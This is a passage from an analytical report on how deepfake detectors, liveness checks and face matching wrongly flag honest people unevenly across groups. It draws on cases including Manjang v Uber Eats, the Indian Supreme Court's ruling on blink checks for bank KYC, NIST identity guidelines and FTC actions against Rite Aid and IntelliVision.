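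A deepfake detector would catch only some applicants who use stolen identities. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* describes a man who sold stolen identities that North Koreans used to get jobs at 40 US companies. A buyer could attend the interview with their own face and voice, and a detector would correctly label the video as real. To expose the fraud, the employer would have to compare the applicant's face with a reliable photo of the person whose identity was stolen.

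This also makes it hard to say how common deepfaked applicants are, because most of the published figures count fraud of every kind:

- Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,000 job candidates, and 6% admitted that they had posed as someone else in an interview or had someone pose as them. Gartner also forecasts that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028.
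- The startup Endorsed found patterns of North Korean fraud in half of applications for remote IT jobs, according to Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*.
- In 41% of cases, security leaders say their organisation has already hired a fake candidate, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Rising Risk of Candidate Fraud and How Hiring Teams are Responding* (2026), the announcement of a panel that included the head of a hiring-software company.

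Endorsed's figure comes from a vendor and counts suspicious patterns, not confirmed frauds. It also counts applications rather than people, and one group of fraudsters can send thousands. Gartner's survey is better evidence about people, although some candidates presumably hid what they had done. But having a friend sit the interview does not require a deepfake, so even 6% could be far above the share of applicants who use deepfakes.

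### Detectors in interviews and in checks before hiring

An employer can check an applicant's identity before making an offer or sending out a laptop, using the same document check, face matching and liveness check that a bank uses. The applicant has to take a selfie, so they at least know they are being checked.

In a video interview, by contrast, a deepfake detector can analyse the video and sound of the call without asking the applicant to do anything. Unless the employer mentions it, the applicant may not know that the detector is running or that it has flagged them. Gartner (2025) told a conference in October that 81% of organisations were turning to video interviews to combat candidate fraud, but that figure does not measure how many of them run a detector.

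Detectors often score single frames or short clips, so the false alarm rate for a whole interview is higher than the rate for one clip. Suppose the software scores a half-hour interview every ten seconds, which gives 180 scores, and alerts the interviewer if any score crosses the threshold. If each clip of a real person had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about one honest applicant in six would trigger an alert. Averaging the scores over the whole call would avoid most of these errors. Employers comparing products therefore need the false alarm rate per interview.

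Some honest applicants also have a poor connection, blur their background or use a virtual camera to add effects. Software that detects injection attacks may flag the virtual camera. The gaps in error rates described earlier for fake-video detectors may differ on compressed video calls, but an employer could measure them on calls with its current staff.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the employer responds. The interviewer could ask the applicant to do something that a deepfake handles badly. Deloitte describes a security firm that exposed a deepfaked candidate partly by asking them to wave a hand in front of their face. This is an informal active liveness check, and as with other such checks, some disabled people cannot do what is asked. The employer could also ask for a full identity check or reject the applicant without telling them why. An honest applicant has a chance to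 correct the mistake only if the employer tells them about the flag or gives them another check.

### How many flagged applicants are real

Suppose groups A and B each have 5,000 applicants, of whom 1% are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fakes in both groups. It wrongly flags 2% of the real applicants in group A and 6% of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 4,950 | 4,950 |
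| Real applicants flagged | 99 | 297 |
| Fake applicants flagged (average) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Share of flags that fall on real people | 68% | 86% |
| Real applicants who pass | 98% | 94% |

The detector flags 491 people, 396 of whom are real. If the employer rejects everyone flagged, it loses about four real applicants for every fake it stops. Giving each flagged person a second, ten-minute check would take about 82 hours of staff time. But an employer with 10,000 applicants for a few dozen jobs might lose little by rejecting all 491, since it would still have plenty of good candidates. The errors harm the applicants almost exclusively, so the employer has little reason to reduce them.

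The next table shows how those shares change if more applicants are fake. It keeps the detector the same and assumes that everyone counted in Gartner's 6% survey figure and 25% forecast used a deepfake.

| Share of applicants who are fake | Flags in group A that fall on real people | Flags in group B that fall on real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | 86% |
| 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 6% | 16% |

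If few fraudsters use deepfakes, most flags are wrong, but an employer who believes the highest estimates would treat a flag as strong evidence of fraud.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have long used a rule of thumb to identify hiring practices that may discriminate. An employer calculates the share of applicants it selects from each racial, ethnic or sex group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. A result below four fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence that the practice disadvantages that group. In the example, 94% divided by 98% is 0.96, which is well above the threshold, even though members of B are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

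The rule misses this harm because it compares the people who pass, and nearly everyone passes. If the detector wrongly flags a share $a$ of group A, the ratio stays at 0.8 or above until the share it flags in group B exceeds

$$1-0.8(1-a)=0.2+0.8a$$

If $a$ is 2%, B's rate can be as high as 21.6%, almost eleven times A's. If the detector flagged no real applicants in A, it could flag a fifth of those in B without breaching the rule.

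The rule is more sensitive when few people pass. Pass rates of 10% and 6% also differ by four points, but their ratio is 0.6. A fraud check is designed to stop only a small minority, so most people pass it. Its effects can also combine with those of other steps. Six steps in a row with a ratio of 0.96 each would give a combined ratio of 0.78, so an employer who looked only at the separate steps would miss a breach in the whole process.

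The guidelines that contain the rule also allow smaller differences to count if they are significant both statistically and in practice. With 4,950 real applicants in each group, a standard statistical test would easily detect the gap between pass rates of 98% and 94%. But an employer with 50 real applicants from each group would expect one false alarm in A and three in B, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The vendor could find the gap by combining results from all its customers, if it knew the applicants' groups.

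The four-fifths rule does not cover age or disability. If an employer used an active liveness check that failed older people more often, as most of the active checks in the 2024 government trial did, the calculation would not reveal the difference.

The rule may soon be withdrawn. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US employment regulator, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain it, and its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 that would take effect in January, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. Employers could still be liable for neutral practices that harm one group more than another, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. Rescinding the guidelines would remove a familiar indicator of such harm, though it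 was already a poor indicator for false alarms.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Some platforms keep checking people's identities after they start work, to stop them from lending or selling their accounts. The best-documented dispute over these checks concerns Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier of African descent who began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The app required him to take selfies, which Uber compared with his profile photo, so the case was about face matching rather than liveness checks or deepfake detectors.

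On the evening of 30 April 2021, Uber told Manjang by email that it was permanently suspending him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, it told him in another message that he had failed a facial recognition check. He denied sharing the account, said the algorithm appeared to be racist and asked for a person to look at his photos. The next day Uber confirmed its decision, citing continued mismatches. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), a preliminary judgment, sets out these messages and both sides' arguments.

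Manjang claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (punishing someone for complaining about discrimination). He argued that facial recognition makes more errors on people from ethnic minorities, so Black couriers were more likely to fail the checks and lose their work. He also objected that Uber had removed him without a phone call or a proper human review.

Uber replied that software had never rejected Manjang. Couriers could choose whether a computer or a person reviewed their selfies. Between September 2020 and April 2021, he completed 43 checks and chose the computer for 36 of them, all of which he passed. Of the other seven, he failed one, on 1 December 2020, when human reviewers decided that his selfie did not match his profile photo. Uber said it had removed him because four attempts to log in on 28 and 29 April suggested that more than one person was using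 the account.

Uber also admitted several mistakes. Its staff had sent Manjang's complaint to the wrong team and given him standard replies with the wrong explanation. Uber restored his account in September 2021 without telling him. When staff later recovered the December selfie, they found that the photo was dark but probably showed him.

Manjang disputed this account, saying that the app had often rejected his selfies and asked for new ones, and that Uber's records left out these attempts. A witness for Uber replied that the check had not worked in such cases, and that this did not count against the courier. If that is right, the 36 passes show that the software did not mistake Manjang for someone else, but not how many attempts he needed.

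Uber asked the tribunal to dismiss the case. The judge refused in July 2022 because Uber's records were only part of the evidence, and no document before the tribunal confirmed the unusual log-ins. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) largely confirmed that decision and mentions a 17-day final hearing planned for November 2024. The two sides settled in March 2024, and Manjang received a payment. The law firm BCLP (2024) noted that no tribunal would therefore decide whether the software was racially biased.

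The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, had helped fund the case. The EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* attributes Manjang's removal to a failed recognition check and a later automated process, which differs from Uber's account. It also criticises Uber for not giving him a clear explanation or an effective way to challenge the decision. Uber said in BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* that its checks included "robust human review", but by its account a person carried out the only check he failed.

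The case is weak evidence of biased software but much stronger evidence of a bad appeals process. Manjang had to bring a legal claim to learn that, according to Uber, the reason he had been given was wrong, and sending better selfies could not have corrected a mistake about log-ins.

### How repeated checks add up

If a check wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest workers and the errors are independent, the chance that a worker gets at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

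$$1-(1-f)^n$$

The table uses the false alarm rates from the hiring example, 2% for group A and 6% for group B. The last row uses the number of checks that Manjang completed in less than eight months.

| Checks | At least one false alarm, A | At least one false alarm, B | Two or more, A | Two or more, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 33% | 71% | 6% | 34% |
| 43 | 58% | 93% | 21% | 74% |

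After 20 checks, most honest workers in B have had a false alarm, even though each check is 94% accurate for them. A platform that suspended people after one failure would soon lose much of its honest workforce, so it might wait for a second failure. When Manjang was removed, Uber's policy was to deactivate a courier who failed again at any time after a first failure, subject to appeal. A courier who registered a substitute after the first failure got a fresh start. Waiting for a second failure protects many people in both groups, but after 20 checks members of B are almost six times as likely as members of A to have lost their account, compared with three times as likely to fail a single check. Letting old failures expire would reduce the risk for workers who are checked often.

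Even when the error rate is the same for everyone, workers who are checked more often are more likely to be wrongly flagged. At a 2% false alarm rate, 43 checks would wrongly flag 58% of honest workers at least once, compared with 33% for 20 checks. Manjang's union, the ADCU, said that Uber had singled him out for excessive checks, and he alleged that white colleagues faced fewer. Uber called this speculation because he had named no one for comparison. Uber could have settled the point by counting selfie requests by ethnic group in its own records.

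Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a worker brings the same face, and often the same phone, to every check. Suppose 90% of group B have a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check and the other 10% have a 51% chance. The average is still 6%. After 20 checks, about 26% of the group would have at least one false alarm, instead of 71%, and about 12% would have two or more, instead of 34%. The total number of false alarms would be the same, but a tenth of the workers would get 85% of them, about ten each. Those workers would lose their accounts under any rule based on the number of failures.

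To tell this pattern from independent errors, a platform would have to measure both the share of checks that fail and the number of workers in each group who fail repeatedly.

Human reviewers can misjudge the same photos as the software. Uber required at least two of three reviewers to agree before rejecting a selfie. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 5% of genuine selfies and their errors were independent, at least two would reject the same one only about 0.7% of the time. But Manjang's reviewers all judged the same dark photo. Asking for a new photo in better light would probably have helped more than adding a fourth reviewer.

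Job applicants can also face repeated errors, for example when they apply to 20 employers that all use the same detector. If the errors were independent, false alarms would lead one or two of those employers to reject an applicant, but all 20 could do so if the software consistently misjudges the applicant's face or voice. Each employer would see only its own rejection and would have no way to notice the pattern.

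Workers can also fail a check because their appearance has changed since the platform stored their photo. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that US delivery workers, including people from West Africa and Türkiye, have described losing their accounts for reasons that included an app's failure to recognise them after they changed their appearance. A worker whose stored photo is out of date needs a way to replace it, such as an appointment where staff confirm their identity and take a new picture, because repeating the check would not help.

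## Bank identity checks and the Indian ruling on blinking

Some bank customers will never be able to do what a liveness check requires. In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. Staff insisted that she blink for the camera, which her injuries prevented, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. The bank later made an exception for her (Roy, 2025, *Supreme Court Issues 20 Directions to Ease KYC for Visually Impaired*), but she and other survivors still went to the Supreme Court to have the rules changed for everyone.

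### The two petitions

The Supreme Court of India heard their case together with that of Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, and its judgment, *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2025), sets out what each side said. Indian money-laundering rules require banks to verify their customers' identities, which is known as "know your customer" or KYC. The rules require a "live photograph" and forbid a picture of a printed photo, but don't define how to tell them apart. Banks and their suppliers came up with their own tests. Some asked customers to blink, while others asked them to read out a random code or write it down and hold it up. Many apps took the picture automatically once they detected a face and a blink.

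The survivors said this had stopped them from opening bank accounts and buying SIM cards. Blind people ran into trouble earlier in the process, because the apps gave no spoken guidance on where to hold the phone, whether the light was good enough or which side of an identity card was facing up. Many blind people sign with a thumbprint, but no provider accepted an image of one. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, also prohibited prompting on video calls, so a blind customer could not get help from a relative or the bank's staff. That ban presumably protects people being coached by a fraudster.

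None of the regulators defended requiring people to blink. The Reserve Bank said it had never required it, and that staff on a video call could ask varied questions instead. The securities regulator listed nodding, facial expressions and holding up a code as alternatives. The telecoms department had abolished paper applications from January 2024, then restored them for disabled people that March after Prasun complained. The rules therefore allowed alternatives, but clerks can do little to offer one if their app accepts only a blink, and the petitioners said that many firms refused to use them.

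Requiring customers to blink served almost no purpose in the procedure known in the rules as "digital KYC", where a bank official meets the customer in person and takes the photo. The official can already see that the customer is alive. A liveness check could still catch an official who photographs a picture of someone who isn't there, but the rules already require the official to make a declaration about the photo and attach a live photo of themselves.

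### The constitutional reasoning

Article 21 of India's constitution protects life and personal liberty. Earlier decisions had held that this includes accessibility for disabled people, and that the disability rights act of 2016 has almost constitutional status. The judges added that people now reach banking, healthcare, education and welfare largely through digital platforms. Someone who cannot use these platforms loses much of what Article 21 is meant to protect, so they held that digital access is part of the right. They read the article together with the constitution's guarantees of equality, and extended the state's duty to older people, rural residents and others whom digital services often exclude.

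The petitioners had a more specific claim under the 2016 act. It gives disabled people the right to control their financial affairs equally with others and the right to "reasonable accommodation", meaning adjustments that do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden.

Because the regulators accepted the complaints, the judges did not have to decide how much extra fraud would make an adjustment an undue burden. The act also allows unequal treatment that is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim, and preventing fraud is plainly a legitimate aim. A bank could therefore still argue that a particular alternative is too risky, but it would have much more trouble defending a process that offers no alternative.

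### The directions and what has changed since

The court issued 20 directions. The Reserve Bank had to tell banks to adopt other ways of confirming liveness and clarify that they could enrol customers by video call, where blinking is optional. Regulated firms must have certified specialists audit their apps and must include blind people when they test new ones. Jain told Scroll.in that systems would keep excluding disabled people until disabled people helped to create them. Other directions cover thumbprints, paper applications for phone customers, helplines, and review by an officer who can override an automated rejection.

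The directions do not forbid blink checks, so an app can still begin with one. They do not expressly lift the ban on prompting, although Jain had asked for a remedy, and they do not require banks to publish refusal rates. Application forms must record the type and degree of a customer's disability, but this information is kept in the account records, which would leave out anyone who never got an account.

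The Department of Telecommunications passed the order on to phone companies within two weeks, in *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025). The securities regulator followed on 23 May, according to TaxGuru. On 14 August, the Reserve Bank of India told banks to comply "as applicable" in a circular, *Compliance with Hon’ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025). The same day, it amended its KYC rules with immediate effect (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). Under the amended rules, liveness checks must not exclude people with special needs, and an officer must give each application real consideration and record the reason for any rejection.

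The amendment is narrower than it looks. Its sentence about liveness is in the paragraph on video calls. It adds no wording to the separate procedure for a "live photograph", which the court had specifically told the Reserve Bank to address, and that procedure depends on the general circular. A bank must record why it rejected someone, but the amendment does not require it to tell them. The amendment also does not mention the ban on prompting.

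In January 2026, the National Housing Bank told housing finance companies to comply with the accessibility rules, which the Reserve Bank had by then carried over into a new set of directions. Yadav (2026) reported in *RBI Re-KYC Alert For Bank Customers, Know How To Update Details* that by November existing customers could update their details by self-declaration, online or at a branch, with special camps running until the end of December. Self-declaration may allow some people to avoid using a camera at all.

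This is good evidence that regulators acted, but weak evidence that the apps have changed. It is unclear how many banks have added an alternative to blinking, or how often disabled applicants now succeed. The Reserve Bank could find out by having disabled volunteers try to open accounts at each large bank, and could publish the results.

### Three ways to fail in front of a camera

The app cannot take a usable picture until the camera accepts the customer's face, and only then can the liveness check or the matcher make a mistake. Failures of the camera, the liveness check and the matcher need different remedies. Better face matching would not have helped someone whose app had not detected a blink.

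*Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) describes a person with a small, receding jaw who tried to register their face on a Google Pixel 9. The phone kept prompting them to raise their chin and never reached the stage of comparing two faces. They eventually gave up and unlocked it another way.

Failures like this are easy to leave out of the statistics, and an invented example shows how much difference that makes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 honest applicants have a facial difference, such as scarring, paralysis or an unusually shaped jaw. The camera never accepts 40% of these 100 people, compared with 1% of everyone else. Of those it does accept, the liveness check wrongly flags 5% of people with a facial difference and 2% of the others. The matcher then fails to recognise 5% and 1%, respectively.

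| | No facial difference | Facial difference |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,900 | 100 |
| Camera never accepts the face | 99 | 40 |
| Liveness check labels them fake | 196 | 3 |
| Matcher finds no match | 96 | 3 |
| Pass | 9,509 | 54 |
| Refused, as a share of those photographed | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Refused, as a share of all applicants | 4.0% | 46% |

A vendor who counted only completed checks would report an overall refusal rate of 3.0%, almost the same as the rate for people without a facial difference. Even if the vendor broke the results down by group, the rate for people with a facial difference would appear to be 9.8%, when it is really 46%. The US government's liveness tests avoid part of this error by counting a failure to give an answer as a false alarm. But the General Services Administration's study of whole identity checks left out everyone who did not finish, and a bank's own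 records may do the same if the app sends nothing until it has a picture. *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* (Brown, 2026) also distinguishes accuracy from access, and adds that users need to be able to recover on their own after a failure.

### How often people with facial differences fail

Real figures are scarce. In late 2024, the campaign group Face Equality International launched a survey of adults with facial differences, which Che describes. It got 60 usable responses. Among people who had tried each technology, these shares said it worked only sometimes, occasionally or never:

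- 38% for unlocking a phone
- 46% for secure apps, including banking apps
- 58% for passport gates

People who had experienced trouble were probably more likely to respond, so the true shares could be much lower. Even with a random sample of 60 people who all answered the question about apps, the 46% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The survey had no comparison group, and some people without a facial difference would also say that passport gates work only sometimes. Respondents also could not know which step had failed. The survey is decent evidence that the problem recurs in ordinary use, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate for any product.

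One respondent could open their banking app using their phone's face recognition, but then a bank required its own face registration, which could not recognise them, so they could not make transfers. Another found that an iPhone had trouble recognising them at different stages of healing. Testing during a single laboratory visit would miss this kind of failure.

In 2024, a liveness product from iProov earned a certificate from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in. In laboratory tests, the product wrongly rejected 0.14% of genuine attempts, about one in 700. According to Che, the certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences. If one genuine attempt in a thousand came from someone with a facial difference, the product could have rejected all of those attempts and still achieved 0.14%. A buyer who wants to know how well a product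 works for disabled people needs a test that deliberately recruits them, because a general sample will contain too few.

### After a refusal

The app usually lets the user try again first, but this does not help someone who can't blink. The app could switch to another method after two or three failures.

A member of staff may then review the case. The court's direction on human review and the Reserve Bank's rule on recording reasons both cover rejected applications. Someone stuck at the camera screen may never have submitted an application, in which case neither would apply. The helpline that the court ordered matters more for these people, provided that the app shows its number on that screen.

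A bank may then send the customer to a branch. The petitioners said that firms operating only online might have no office near the customer's home or work. Prasun was already in a branch, but the staff relied on the same kind of camera check. Proving identity in person works as a fallback only if staff have the authority and the software to complete the application without the failed step.

A phone company that refuses someone a SIM card also makes it harder for them to prove their identity to a bank without a camera, because banks send one-time passwords by text message. The rules help by allowing a relative's number for some messages, but this makes the customer less independent. A survivor told Scroll.in that she had feared blinking requirements would spread to tickets, boarding passes and cash machines.

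The stakes are higher for existing customers, because the bank already holds their money. Banks periodically require customers to update their identity details, and a failed update can put the account at risk. From July 2027, Indian banks will follow a common procedure for temporarily blocking withdrawals linked to suspected fraud, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026). It is unclear whether a failed liveness check could contribute to such a block. If it could, a customer wrongly rejected by the check might be unable to pay rent.

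### Why banks tighten their checks

In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023. Its alert describes criminals who alter or generate identity documents, photos and videos to pass identity checks. The warning signs include a customer who uses a third-party webcam program during a live check, one who tries to switch to another means of communication because of technical glitches, and an image that detection software flags as a deepfake.

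Honest people can show all of these signs, particularly if they have a poor connection or a face that the software handles badly. The alert cautions that no single sign proves fraud. It relies on banks' reports of suspicious activity, which can increase when banks look harder as well as when there is more crime.

A bank that comes to believe attacks are more common has a rational reason to tighten its threshold. The invented example from the first section illustrates the effect for 100,000 applications, with the honest ones split evenly between groups A and B. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest cuts misses from 5.3% to 1.0% and raises false alarms in both groups.

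| Share of applications that are attacks | Extra attacks stopped | Extra honest people flagged | Honest people flagged per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | about 6,500 | about 1,500 |
| 1% | 43 | about 6,400 | about 150 |

If each honest person flagged costs the bank $20 in lost business and staff time, the strict threshold saves the bank money if a successful attack costs it more than about $30,000 in the first case, or $3,000 in the second. In both cases, about 70% of the extra false alarms fall on group B. The calculation includes only the bank's own losses, so the harm to a person who cannot get an account counts only if a regulator or court makes the bank pay for it.

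In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026) reported that India's Supreme Court wanted banks to bear some responsibility for losses from a common scam, in which criminals pose as police on a video call and frighten people into sending money. The government's cybercrime portal received 21,928 complaints about the scam in the first eight months of the year, involving more than ₹647 crore (₹6.47 billion), or roughly ₹295,000 per complaint. The court had earlier told regulators to make identity checks more accessible, but liability for fraud would give banks a stronger motive to make those checks stricter.

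Those figures support strict liveness checks less than they seem to. The victims of these scams make the payments themselves, so they would pass a liveness check. A stricter check could stop criminals from opening accounts under stolen identities to receive the money, but it would not stop someone from opening an account with their own face and then lending or selling the account to criminals. The portal's figures do not show how many receiving accounts were of each kind.

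Even so, banks have a good case that lax checks hurt honest customers. Someone whose identity is stolen may have to contest debts they never took on, and an account opened with a fake face can receive money stolen from many other people. A bank's check differs from a phone's because skipping it may put someone else at risk. Apple lets iPhone owners turn off the requirement to look at the screen with their eyes open, and warns that this removes a safeguard, but the owner is accepting a risk to their own phone. An applicant who skips a bank's liveness check may be using another person's identity card.

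### Comparing the fallbacks

The cost and fraud columns below are judgements based on how each method works, since the Indian case produced no measurements of either.

| Fallback | Who it helps | Cost to the bank | Exposure to fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another task, such as nodding | People who can do the new task | Low once the app supports it | Higher if attackers know the task in advance |
| Coloured light from the screen, with no movement | People who cannot blink or turn their head | Low per check, but may require a new supplier | Depends on the product |
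| Video call with trained staff | Most people with a good connection, if staff may guide them | Staff time for each call | Live deepfakes and staff errors |
| Human review of the failed picture | People whose picture reached the bank | A few minutes of staff time | The reviewer may be fooled by the same fake |
| Meeting in person | People near a branch, or those whom staff can visit | Highest | Forged documents and lookalikes, but no injected video |

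Offering another task is the cheapest option and helped define the Indian case, but it does little for people who can't see the screen or hold a phone steady. In the US trials with live volunteers, older people had more trouble with active checks in general, so swapping one movement for another may not help them much. It also slightly weakens security. If an app picks one of four movements at random, a fraudster with a single prerecorded clip has a one-in-four chance of having the right one. If a customer can do only one of the four and the app always asks for it, a clip of that movement works every time. A deepfake that responds live would defeat either version, so this weakness matters less as such tools spread.

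The coloured-light method, which iProov uses, does not require the user to blink, and Che notes that a working alternative was available years before the case reached court. Users still have to get their face into the frame, so blind people would also need spoken guidance.

A video call is probably the best general fallback. Staff can adapt to the person, and unlike a review of stored pictures, a call can help someone whose face the camera software never accepted. In the example with 10,000 applicants, a ten-minute call for each of the 437 people refused would take about 73 hours of staff time, or 26 seconds per application. But Indian banks can offer blind customers a fair call only if the Reserve Bank relaxes the ban on prompting. The Reserve Bank could allow practical help, such as telling someone to move the phone to the left, and keep the ban on suggesting answers.

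Meeting in person prevents injection attacks, and India's rules already allow the official to visit the customer. But visits are expensive, and they are a poor substitute for an app if only disabled people have to wait for them. Sharing the results would reduce the number of visits, since one could serve for a bank account, a pension and an insurance policy. The court ordered a mechanism for customers to pass a completed check from one institution to another through a central registry, where insurers already have to look for an existing record. A fraudster who passed the first check could reuse it too, so that check would need to be reliable.

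Banks rightly worry that attackers will choose the weakest route. If the app misses 1% of attacks and staff on video calls miss 5%, fraudsters will claim they can't blink in order to get a video call. Demanding a disability certificate would deter some of them, but it would also exclude people recovering from surgery and anyone who has never applied for a certificate. A bank would do better to bring the video call up to the app's standard, by testing staff with staged attacks and checking the call for injected video, and then let any customer choose it without giving a reason.

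## How United States rules treat unequal detector errors

US law does not recognise the constitutional right to digital access that allowed the Indian court to order banks to offer alternatives to blinking. Someone whom a detector wrongly flags in the US therefore has to rely on rules written for other purposes: federal guidelines for online identity checks, consumer protection law and discrimination law. None of them clearly limits how much the false alarm rates of liveness checks or deepfake detectors can differ between groups. Federal agencies have also retreated from the part of discrimination law that best fits the problem.

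### The federal identity guidelines

The most detailed requirements are in the federal Digital Identity Guidelines, which NIST calls SP 800-63-4. The word "shall" in them marks a requirement, and "should" marks only a recommendation. Temoshok and colleagues set these requirements for a remote check:

| Step | Most honest users it may refuse | Most attacks it may miss | Test results the provider must share |
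|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 10% | 10% | Published |
| Face matching | 1% | 1 in 10,000 false matches | Published, at least in summary |
| Liveness check | No limit | Under 7% | Published, at least in summary |
| Analysis for forged media | No limit | No limit | Miss rates, to client organisations on request |

A provider could therefore meet the liveness requirement with a threshold so strict that it rejects many honest people, without breaching any limit on false alarms.

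Providers must have independent bodies periodically test their face matching and attack detection, including performance across demographic groups. They must also assess the technology in conditions close to real use, with the kinds of devices their users are likely to have. A test on well-framed photos, like NIST's in 2023, would not meet the second requirement on its own.

It is less clear whether the guidelines limit the gap between groups in liveness errors. They say that no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate, but this limit applies to "biometric verification technologies", and both of its worked examples are face-matching errors. A provider could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover liveness checks. If it did, a product with the same error rates as active checks in the 2024 government trial (20% for people over 45 and 9% for younger people) would fail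 unless people over 45 made up nearly two thirds of its users.

The rules for deepfake detectors are weaker. A provider must test its software on both forged and genuine media to estimate both kinds of error, but it is specifically required to disclose only the miss rates. The guidelines' main volume, by Temoshok and colleagues, separately requires suppliers to give the results of all their testing to organisations that use their technology. An agency should therefore be able to get a detector's false alarm rate, but the public may never see it, and the supplier does not have to break it down by group.

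Providers must offer people who fail a check a complaints process that is easy to find, with staff who can override any software used to settle complaints. They should also offer "trusted referees", trained staff who help people whom the usual process does not suit, including older and disabled people. At the middle of the three assurance levels, a provider may avoid automated face matching by mailing a code to the applicant's address or having staff compare the applicant's face with the photo on their identity document.

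The mailed code and a meeting in person would both help someone who can't pass a liveness check, but the other options may not. If staff compare stored pictures later, the provider must still run a liveness check. On a video call, staff must introduce random cues, such as asking the applicant to move. If a provider applied the rule about cues rigidly, the blinking problem would recur in its fallback.

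NIST's guidelines bind federal agencies' online services, except national security systems, and in practice also affect companies that check identities for those agencies. Private companies and state governments "may consider" using them. An agency can replace a requirement with another safeguard if it documents its reasons and the remaining risk. NIST requires agencies to consider legitimate users who cannot get into a service or give up trying, but a refused applicant cannot sue an agency solely for breaching the guidelines.

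### Rite Aid, IntelliVision and claims about accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company for using a deepfake detector or liveness check carelessly or for exaggerating how well it works. Its 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid concerned careless use of a different tool, face matching. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used software that compared shoppers' faces with pictures of suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not asked how accurate the software was before installing it, had used poor-quality images and had not tracked false matches. Staff followed innocent customers, searched them or ordered them to leave.

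The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in areas where the largest racial group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white. This is weak evidence that the software was biased, because the comparison used the store's neighbourhood rather than the race of the person flagged, and the stores' cameras or lighting may have differed. But the FTC's case did not depend on proving bias in the software, because it faulted Rite Aid for failing to look for the errors. The same charge could apply to a company that installs an untested deepfake detector.

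The proposed settlement would bar Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and require it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid used any other automated biometric security system, it would have to tell people when it acted against them based on the system's output and answer their complaints in writing. Job applicants whom a detector flags without their knowledge do not have these protections.

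The FTC alleged that IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, lacked evidence for its advertised claims that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and that a photo or video could not fool its anti-spoofing technology. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

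The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* sets out the 20-year order, which bars false claims about accuracy, differences in performance by gender, ethnicity or skin tone, and the detection of spoofing or liveness. IntelliVision may claim that its software is accurate or unbiased only if competent testing supports the claim. Its records must include the number of people and images tested and, where applicable, their demographics and skin tones. Violations could cost up to $51,744, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision*.

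However, the order does not require IntelliVision to make its error rates more even or to publish them. The company could comply by selling the same software and dropping the claims. Such a case mainly helps buyers who compare vendors' advertising. A vendor that has never measured the differences in its error rates can avoid a similar case by not mentioning bias.

### Whether the FTC's enforcement has continued

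*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC still pursues false claims about AI but has dropped some broader theories of harm. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened innovation. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The commissioners concluded that the mere possibility of misuse did not break the law.

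The recent case closest to deepfake detection concerns Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. According to the FTC's April 2025 announcement, the company trained the detector mainly on academic writing but advertised it for general use, where an FTC official said it "did no better than a coin toss". The final order requires reliable evidence for any claim about how well such a product works. The same reasoning would apply to a vendor that tested a deepfake detector on studio recordings and advertised its accuracy on ordinary phone calls.

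In a proposed policy statement of July 2026, the FTC accepted that wrong outputs are not in themselves illegal. A company may still deceive customers if it misstates how likely errors are, or if it secretly designs the system for a goal other than accuracy. A vendor that gives up some overall accuracy to make its error rates more even would therefore be wise to tell its customers.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have cancelled the IntelliVision order. That order looks safer from cancellation than the Rytr order because it targets false claims and because the commissioners approved it 5–0, including Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency. Whether the FTC will bring another case like the one against Rite Aid is harder to judge. Only the FTC can sue under the FTC Act, which exempts banks.

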